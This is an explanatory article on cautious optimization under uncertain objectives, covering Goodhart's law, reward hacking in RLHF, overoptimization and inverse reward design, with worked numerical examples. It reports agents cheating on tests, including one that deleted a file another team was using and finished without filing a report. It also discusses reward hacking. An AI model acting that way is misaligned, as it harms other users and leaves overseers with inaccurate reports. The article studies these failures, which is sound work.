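# Cautious optimization when the intended goal is uncertain

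## The problem and three ways to act on an incomplete objective

Cautious optimization is a family of methods for AI systems whose objective may be incomplete. A designer writes down a goal, or collects data from which the system learns one, and the resulting objective usually captures most of what the designer cares about. But if it leaves out something that matters, a system that searches hard for a high score will sacrifice that thing whenever doing so raises the score even slightly. Cautious methods treat the objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, and they restrain the system where that evidence is weak.

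The main example in *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) is driving. Nobody knows how to turn "drive safely and comfortably" into a formula, so engineers may train a self-driving car to predict what human drivers do and score it on the accuracy of its predictions. Suppose they compare a smoother model, which predicts slightly better on wide roads, with a safer model, which predicts better at rare hazards. Faced with an obstacle, the smoother model might assign equal probability to steering around it and hitting it. Obstacles are so rare that this error barely lowers its average score, and its small gains on wide roads more than compensate. The smoother model then scores higher, even though it is far more likely to kill someone. The score and the desired result do coincide in some tasks, such as proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker accepts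 valid proofs and nothing else. Driving and most of what people want from AI have no such checker.

The general pattern is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when people turn it into a target, comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) gives the example of a department that sets out to maximize its publication count. The department may do better research for a while, until its members start flooding journals with variations of the same paper. The law is an adage and doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly. People also have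 good reasons to keep using imperfect measures, since what they care about is often too complicated to measure.

The worry about AI grows with its ability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most recorded cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. They are concerned about much stronger systems. A humanoid robot that runs on an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score would do everything in its power to reach high-scoring outcomes, which might look nothing like the world people live in. On this account, serious harm requires competence, so a record of harmless failures is only limited reassurance.

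Current systems already show the mild form. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios: 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All three came out within a week of one another in November 2026, so a recent model evidently need not have a high rate. But these tests can't count the shortcuts that nobody thought to look for, which are the ones that matter most here.

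### Terms

A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes; the number is the *reward*. The *true reward*, which experimenters sometimes call the gold reward, expresses what the designer wants. The system never sees it directly. What the system has is a *proxy reward*, an objective that it received or learned and that matches the true reward only approximately. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. If $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ when the system follows policy $\pi$, the policy's expected reward under a reward function $r$ is

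$$V(\pi, r) = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, r(o),$$

and to optimize is to search for the policy that makes this number as large as possible. The *candidate set* is the collection of reward functions that the system treats as possibly being the true one.

A *reference policy* is a trusted or ordinary way of behaving that we compare new policies against. It matters because a proxy usually tracks the intended goal only under some ordinary way of behaving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. While cars drive roughly as people do, higher speed is correlated with shorter commutes, so the proxy seems reasonable to a designer who pictures normal traffic. Optimizing hard for speed makes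 the traffic unlike normal traffic, and the correlation breaks down.

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy in ways that do not improve the true reward, or that reduce it. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy and that optimizing the proxy lead to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward, where the result is also terrible but the objective was never a proxy for the true reward.

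In language models the proxy is usually itself a neural network. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, less a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, here the language model as it stood before this stage of training:

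$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{reward model score}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

$\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. If $\pi$ always gives the same answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives that answer one time in a thousand, the divergence is $\log 1000$, about 6.9.

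Developers can also optimize without further training. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated the item's value. As N grows, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

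*Overoptimization* is the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward continues to rise. The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true score at every point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result as a gold score that first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declines. Outside a synthetic setup, developers have no gold score, and those who watch only the proxy see steady improvement throughout.

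### Two routes

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who designs a robot's reward function with grass and dirt paths in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so whatever value her reward function assigns to it is accidental. Adding numbers to the example lets us compare the robot's options.

A robot receives a reward of 20 for arriving at its destination and loses 1 for each step. Route A takes 12 steps over familiar ground, so its total reward is 20 − 12 = 8. Route B takes only 6 steps, but 2 of them cross terrain that the designer never considered. If the true penalty for a step on that terrain is $c$, route B's total reward is 20 − 4 − 2$c$ = 16 − 2$c$. The robot can also stay where it is, for a reward of 0. Suppose the candidate set contains three values of $c$, corresponding to the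 new terrain being ordinary ground, being somewhat rough, or wrecking the robot.

| True cost of a step on the new terrain | Route A | Route B | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 8 | −84 | 0 |

*Literal optimization* means optimizing the designer's formula exactly as written. The formula gives every step a penalty of 1, whatever the terrain, so route B scores 14 and the robot takes it. That is the right choice in two rows of the table.

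*Worst-case optimization* chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $\min_i V(\pi, r_i)$, its lowest score over the candidates $r_i$. The lowest score is 8 for route A, −84 for route B and 0 for staying put, so the robot takes route A.

*Averaging* weights each candidate by its probability $p_i$ and maximizes $\sum_i p_i V(\pi, r_i)$. Here the answer turns on the weights. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for costs of 1, 3 and 50, route B is worth

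0.90 × 14 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × (−84) = 12.66,

which beats 8, and the robot crosses the unknown terrain. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, route B comes to 9.8 + 2 − 8.4 = 3.4, and the robot takes route A.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average in this way is the same as planning with the mean reward function. In the example, the probabilities affect the choice only through the mean cost of a step on the new terrain, and the robot takes route B only if that mean is below 4. The first set of probabilities gives a mean of 1.67 and the second a mean of 6.3. An averaging robot therefore behaves exactly like a literal one with a different number in its formula. It can still be careful, because a large enough chance of disaster raises the mean, but its caution depends entirely on the probability assigned to disaster. If the only candidates were costs of 1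 and 50, the robot would switch routes once the probability of 50 passed about 6 percent. For terrain that nobody has studied, it is hard to see how anyone could defend an estimate of 3 percent over one of 10, and the robot's survival may depend on which is used.

The worst-case robot ignores probabilities, so it takes route A whether the chance of a cost of 50 is one in ten or one in a million. Its choice depends on which candidates are in the set. If the cost of 50 is removed, route B's lowest score becomes 10 and the robot takes route B. If the cost of 50 stays and the designer adds a candidate on which familiar ground costs 2 per step, route A's lowest score drops to −4 and the robot stays at home. Worst-case optimization therefore gives no protection against lava if the designer never thought of it, and the robot may do nothing if the designer includes too many bad possibilities. Averaging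 shares the first defect, since leaving a candidate out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Even with a sensible set, caution can lower the robot's score. If the new terrain turns out to be ordinary ground, the robot scores 6 less on route A than it would have on route B.

### Where the views part

How much this matters depends on how bad the outcome of optimizing a slightly wrong objective can be. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the pessimistic assumption that if we slightly change an accurate description of human values and optimize the world for the changed version, the result has no value by the original standard. Several theorems give conditions under which something like this happens.

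If the danger is real, one response is to work out where the candidate goals come from. Inverse reward design does this by treating the stated reward as a clue to the goal, written with particular situations in mind. Defenders of averaging over the candidates hold that a system with honest probabilities needs no extra caution. Advocates of planning for the worst plausible goal distrust those probabilities, especially in situations that nobody foresaw. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes this approach, and its candidates are the rewards that correlate with the proxy under a reference policy. Others would limit how hard the system optimizes, for instance with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference policy. Sceptics reply that a designer who forgot the terrain when writing the reward may forget it again when listing the candidates.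 Neth similarly points out that several proxies used together can all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

Some of these disagreements are about facts that experiments can test. A system that compares several learned reward models is warned only where the models disagree, so it matters a great deal whether they fail in the same situations. Other disagreements are about what the system should do after a warning. In the example, staying put scores a harmless 0, but a car in the middle of a junction has no equally safe option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold along with the lava. Finally, training a language model on a cautious reward may not produce a cautious model, because the model only learns from the reward's scores, whereas the robot above computes its choice directly from the candidates.

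## When optimizing a nearly right goal leads to an extreme outcome

Caution has drawbacks, as the robot's longer route showed, so it helps to know how bad the outcome can be without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known pessimistic answer in 2009, when he argued that human value is fragile. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had done either. Yudkowsky thought that there was more than one value whose omission alone would ruin the future, though he did not think this was true of every value.

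*Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, compares a nearly right goal to a nearly right phone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. But phone numbers are unusually sensitive to small errors. A thermostat with a one-degree error makes a room only one degree too warm, which matters little to most people. We can't determine from examples alone whether a slightly wrong goal is more like the phone number or the thermostat.

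*Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes how optimizing a nearly right goal can lead to an extreme outcome. When a system optimizes over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell likens this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." His claim that this happens "often" doesn't specify when it happens or how much harm it does.

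### What happens to a feature that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each feature that people care about. The true reward $U(s)$ rises with every feature, and each feature has a lower bound. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every feature, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. The proxy reward rises with some features and does not depend on the others, which are called "unmentioned". The optimizer changes the world, moving only through feasible states, until the proxy reward is as high as possible.

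"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses a system that recommends content as its main example. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, the true reward rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same thing happens with every other pair of features. The best possible state has 5 of each feature, for a true reward of 20. If diversity and well-being can't fall below 0, optimizing the sum of the other two leads to about 7.1 of each and 0 of the rest, for a true reward of about 14.1.

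The first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a state, every feature left out of the proxy reward is at its lower bound there. If one of these features were above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy reward unchanged and free up resources, because every feature uses some. The optimizer could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count, which would raise the proxy reward. So it would not have settled on the original state.

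The argument relies on the features competing for the same resources. If lowering a feature freed no resources for the others, doing so would not help the optimizer increase the proxy. An extreme state also need not be bad. Neth gives an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, each with a lower bound of 0. The feasible states satisfy $x + y \le 5$, the true reward is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. The optimizer sets $x$ to 0 and $y$ to 5, which gives a true reward of 10, the maximum possible.

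To show that an extreme outcome is also bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For every level $u$ of true reward, the set of states that the available resources allow and that have a true reward of at least $u$ must be *compact*, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Compact here means that the set contains its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or brings true reward below $u$. One way to satisfy the condition is through diminishing returns, where each further unit of a feature adds less true reward for the resources it uses.

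When the condition holds, the possible loss has no limit. For any level $u$, however low, optimizing a proxy that omits a feature eventually brings the true reward down to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough. This is because, starting from the state with the highest proxy reward in the compact set, lowering the omitted feature makes it possible to raise a counted one, so some feasible state has a higher proxy reward. That state must lie outside the set, where the true reward is below $u$. An optimizer that pushes the proxy high enough therefore has to leave the set, whatever path it takes. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete proxy and some path of optimization along which the true reward keeps returning to an acceptable level.

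### When optimizing the proxy makes things worse

Neth doubts that compactness captures what goes wrong. His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below 0. The true reward is $x + y$, and a state is feasible if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best feasible state splits the budget evenly, with $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a true reward of about 6.64. The proxy includes only happiness, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty.

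The optimizer starts at (3, 3), where the true reward is 6. This state uses only 8 + 8 = 16 of the budget of 20, so the optimizer can add some happiness before it has to give up any beauty. After that, it can add more happiness only by giving up beauty.

| | Happiness $x$ | Beauty $y$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
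| | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest proxy reward | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The true reward rises and then falls, much as the gold score does in experiments on language models. Each further unit of beauty given up also adds less happiness than the one before. Giving up the last unit adds only 0.08, but an optimizer that maximizes happiness alone still does it.

If the world instead starts at (2, 2), where the true reward is 4, the optimizer finishes in the same corner with a true reward of 4.25, so the world ends up slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, and Neth's first objection is that we therefore can't use it to tell whether optimizing the proxy will do harm. The damage is limited because beauty can't go below 0. If it could fall to −10, happiness would still reach at most about 4.32, and the true reward would end at about −5.7. The theorem describes what would happen if lower bounds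 were low enough, and in a given case they may not be.

His other objection is that compactness excludes any true reward with a lower bound. If $u$ is below that bound, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least $u$ contains every feasible state, including those with arbitrarily little of some feature. The set is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails. Yet a limit on how bad outcomes can get surely doesn't make proxies safe. Neth demonstrates this by replacing $x + y$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$, which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states the same way. The optimizer that starts at (3, 3) still ends up in a worse state, although compactness no longer holds.

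He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true reward has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. Optimizing the proxy then can't lead to one of the best states, because it drives all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state in which this feature is at its lower bound is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy then leaves the world worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and fails at (2, 2).

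Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a fair agreement wouldn't leave everyone without a representative empty-handed. He supports Actual Balance on the grounds that the present state of the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. That is plausible, but given the first theorem, Actual Balance adds only that losing the feature completely would be worse than the status quo, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Still, a designer can use it to ask whether the proxy in a particular case leaves out anything whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. Safety is an obvious candidate in driving, but other gains may well make up for the loss of a less important feature.

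Neth also separates two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible true reward and the true reward that the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the example. Finding and optimizing the true reward would be worthwhile if the effort involved a smaller loss than that. *Actual proxy loss* compares the result with the starting point, and is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The negative value means that optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) is an improvement, even though the result is far from ideal. The model describes where optimization ends up but has no timescale, so a designer can't use it to predict how long a proxy will remain useful.

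### Changing the proxy or stopping

If the trouble comes from optimizing one fixed proxy for too long, people could replace it along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out how this might go. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

roughly the true reward gained per unit of budget spent on that feature. In Neth's corner, where happiness is 4.25 and beauty is 0, a little extra budget would do 19 times as much good if it went to beauty. A person who could see this would change the proxy.

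How much that person can achieve depends on how the robot behaves between corrections. In the worst case, the robot destroys a great deal of some unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the most the person can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from unmentioned features goes into the proxy. Optimizing a proxy made up of the most sensitive features then improves the true reward, as long as the world stays close to its current state. If the robot instead leaves the unmentioned features exactly as they are, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. If people also keep updating a proxy that covers only the most and least sensitive features, while the robot holds everything else constant, the process converges to the best feasible state,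 given further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$.

Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature and how much each one matters in each state. People who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The robot would also have to keep constant some things that nobody can measure. Neth also objects to the suggestion that a system should simply have coherent preferences, as defined by the standard axioms of decision theory, because a system can satisfy those axioms and still prefer to kill everyone.

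Neth's more modest proposal is to optimize until things start getting worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires only a rough sense of whether the true reward is rising or falling, and he considers it a plausible approach to public policy. It may not lead to the best state, and some harm may occur before anyone stops. The harm may also appear late or be unrelated to the proxy, as when a natural disaster makes things worse while the optimization is helping. With AI, the approach also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

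### Proxies that are wrong about very little

A proxy that ignores beauty altogether is arguably not "nearly right". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* covers proxies that come much closer. In its model, designers train an agent until its reward function provably resembles the true one, and then let it optimize the world. The paper defines an *optimizer* as any procedure that takes a target $g$, an initial probability $p$ for each state and a number $k$ for optimizing power, and returns new probabilities. At $k = 0$ nothing changes. As $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where $g$ is at or near its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which gives state $x$ the probability

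$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

A proxy is *catastrophic* if the expected true reward approaches its lowest possible value as $k$ grows, for every optimizer and every set of initial probabilities that excludes no state. It is *η-catastrophic* if the expected true reward ends up no higher than some number η.

The simplest version has a finite number of states, $N$. Rewards run from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best, and the designers guarantee that the proxy is wrong about at most a share $\beta$ of the states. Suppose people consider some states better than others but none perfect, so no state has a true reward of 1. If the guarantee allows even one mistake ($\beta \ge 1/N$), a catastrophic proxy can meet it. This proxy gives the worst state a reward of 1 and every other state its true reward. The worst state then has the highest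 proxy reward, so a strong enough optimizer will bring it about.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn causes delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper. The others show the result of applying a Boltzmann optimizer to the agent's rewards if all four states start out equally likely.

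| State | True reward | Agent's reward | Probability at $k=0$ | At $k=10$ | At $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

The expected true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and then to 0.006, although the agent is right about three states out of four. The same failure can happen at much higher accuracy, because the number of states doubles with each switch. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and an agent guaranteed to be wrong about at most one in a million could still make the error that ruins the outcome.

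The designers' job is easier when some states are perfect, meaning they have a true reward of 1. If there are $m$ perfect states and the true reward takes at least three different values, a proxy can be catastrophic only if $\beta \ge (m+1)/N$. It must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst state, since otherwise an optimizer might choose a perfect one. If people gave a reward of 1 to the state where both trains go straight, the agent would have to be wrong about at least two of the four states for the proxy to be catastrophic.

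No such relief exists when the world varies continuously. Here the designers guarantee that the proxy rarely differs from the true reward by more than a small tolerance on states drawn from some spread-out testing distribution. For every continuous true reward that ranges from 0 to 1, a catastrophic proxy can still meet this guarantee, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. The construction starts from the true reward and adds a narrow spike at the worst state, so that the proxy reaches 1 there and nowhere else. If the spike is thin enough, the testing distribution almost never lands on it, but a powerful optimizer will find it. The self-driving example, with its rare obstacles, had the same structure.

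The paper's third model returns to features and considers a proxy that Neth had pointed out but not analysed, one that counts every feature and gets only their relative importance wrong. Its theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states from which no feature can rise without another falling. When the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true reward of η or less. For a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, such a point may be the one where it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

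In Neth's example, the weights must be far off to produce an extreme outcome. Suppose the proxy counts happiness $w$ times as heavily as beauty, when the true reward counts them equally. With $w = 2$, the optimizer reaches a true reward of 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. With $w = 5$, it reaches 5.80. It doesn't give up beauty completely until $w = 19$, where it reaches 4.25, the same as if the proxy had left beauty out. On this smooth frontier, a modest error does only modest harm, as with the thermostat. The theorem guarantees at least that the optimizer ends up on the frontier, and the paper concedes that total catastrophe requires a feasible region with a rather unnatural shape.

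### How likely such proxies are

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* states explicitly. A copy of the true reward with a spike at the worst possible state would be an odd function for training to produce, and the paper expects the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. Calculating the odds would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, which suggests giving simpler proxies more weight. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and a suitable choice of language can make a given proxy as probable or improbable as one likes.

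One commenter raised a similar problem at the time in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a collection of replies to Yudkowsky, objecting that a claim about what most possible goals lead to has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to enumerate the goals. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had then been terribly lucky to come up with human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate only because we judge it by the values it gave us. Another commenter agreed that relentless optimization of an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this would take a single agent with an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else. Neth similarly allows that other forces may keep an optimizer from driving every neglected feature to its minimum, but he thinks it unwise to count on them.

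The strength of the optimization matters as much as the odds of a bad proxy. Suppose the proxy scores a million harmless states at 0.9 and one disastrous state at 1, and all are equally likely to begin with. A Boltzmann optimizer with $k = 50$ brings about the disaster roughly once in 6,700 attempts, but with $k = 138$ it does so about half the time. This is why the theorems lead *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* to favour designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

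## The view that a stated reward is evidence about the intended one

The theorems on fragile value allow a proxy to go wrong anywhere, but designers' mistakes are less arbitrary. An engineer who tests a reward function by watching the robot will probably notice an error that changes its behaviour, but is unlikely to notice any other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base inverse reward design on this observation, treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended goal.

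In their example, Alice had only grass and dirt in mind, and her reward function produces good behaviour on both. A second function, identical except for a heavy penalty on lava, would have produced the same behaviour in every test. The tests therefore gave Alice no reason to choose one over the other, and her choice of the first is no evidence that she wants the robot to treat lava like ordinary ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should consider both equally likely, whichever one she wrote. Her penalty for grass did affect the robot's routes in testing, so it is evidence about what she wants, which a robot that doubted her whole formula would discard.

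In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described how a company that makes household robots might fill a warehouse with imitation homes and hire roboticists to adjust the reward function until the robot tidies them properly. The finished function contains a lot of information about tidying homes like those, but it is hard to decide how far to trust it in a real home that contains something the warehouse lacked. More abstract models leave out this link between the reward function's errors and the conditions in which it was tested. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, assume that the proxy reward's errors are unrelated to the environment.

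People interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so, even though the words don't strictly rule it out. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and some model it with two levels of reasoning. A literal listener takes each sentence at its dictionary meaning. The speaker picks a sentence that would give a literal listener the right idea, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from that choice to what the speaker probably meant. In inverse reward design, the literal listener is a robot that optimizes the formula as written, the speaker is Alice, who picks a formula that would make that robot behave well, and the pragmatic listener is the cautious robot.

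The parallel also helps to explain why Alice's failure to penalize lava would be informative only if she had thought about lava. If the speaker had seen only half of the apples, "some are red" would no longer suggest that the rest are not red.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that software that guesses what its user means is harder to predict than software that does what the user types. He compared Google's search engine with Emacs, a text editor. Hadfield-Menell answered that a text editor can do far fewer things, and that for complex AI systems "predictable means predictably bad" much of the time. His reply is fair when following the reward formula literally would take a robot into lava, but it is weaker in a familiar setting where the designer has already watched the robot follow the formula and behave well.

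### From the written reward to the likely goals

The method represents each path $\xi$ the robot might take as a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, and $w^*$ are the weights that express what she wants. The training environment is $\tilde M$.

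The first step is a model of the designer:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big].$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features that the robot produces in training when it optimizes $\tilde w$. Alice is more likely to write a formula if the resulting behaviour serves her true goal well. The number $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight on KL divergence, which has the same symbol) measures how reliably she chooses good formulas. At $\beta = 0$ she picks one at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks one of the best.

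The second step is to reverse the model with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability $P(w)$ for each possible goal:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up $\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)$ over every formula that Alice could have written, each with its own $\tilde\phi$.

For example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with six steps on dirt and the other with four on grass. A step on dirt costs 1. A step on grass costs either 1 or 3, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. Alice can write either number, and she writes 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. If she had written 1, it would have taken the grass route. With $\beta = 1$, the numbers are as follows.

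| True cost of a step on grass | True reward if she writes 3 | True reward if she writes 1 | Chance that she writes 3 | Probability of this cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 89% |

The robot concludes that Alice probably does mind grass, but it allows that she may have made a mistake. If it assumed she was less reliable, with $\beta = 0.5$, its confidence would drop from 89 percent to 78 percent.

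Now suppose there is also lava, and that stepping on it lowers the reward by either 1 or 50, again with equal probability. The training map contains no lava, so no formula that Alice might have written could have produced a path with lava in it. The lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is therefore zero for every formula, and the lava weight multiplies zero both in the numerator and throughout $\tilde Z$. This makes Alice's choice equally likely under either penalty, so the probability of each stays at one half, and more maps without lava would not change it.

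The method thus identifies where the robot should be uncertain, which is valuable because nobody has to list the dangers. But how uncertain the robot should be about lava depends entirely on the prior, which the robot's builders have to choose.

The normalizing constant is hard to compute, but it can't be left out. In the example, Alice's formula leads to a true reward of −6 in both rows, so the robot learns about grass only by comparing that with what her other formula would have achieved. In a realistic problem she could have written infinitely many formulas, and to evaluate each one the robot must work out how it would have behaved under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. In one, they draw a limited number of formulas at random, work out the behaviour for each and add up the results. They found that it helped to include the goal under consideration as one of the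 formulas.

The other approximation replaces the sum over formulas with an integral over paths:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\!\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

This comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer a goal by observing behaviour. The robot acts as if it had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations, each with the features $\tilde\phi$, and this number increases with its trust in Alice. It then uses her formula only as a description of good behaviour on the training maps, as it should under the theory.

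### Planning against the worst sampled goal

The last step is to choose a path. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a robot that averaged over the possible goals might still drive straight through the lava, since for all it has learned, lava could be a magic carpet that takes it to the gold. He and his colleagues instead draw a sample of weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior, meaning the probabilities after Bayes' rule, and plan for the worst of them. They tried this in two ways:

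$$\text{whole path:}\quad \max_\xi\, \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\qquad \text{each step:}\quad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the cell that the robot occupies at step $t$. The whole-path version is ordinary worst-case optimization over the sampled goals. The step-by-step version is more cautious, because a different sample can supply the lowest reward at each step.

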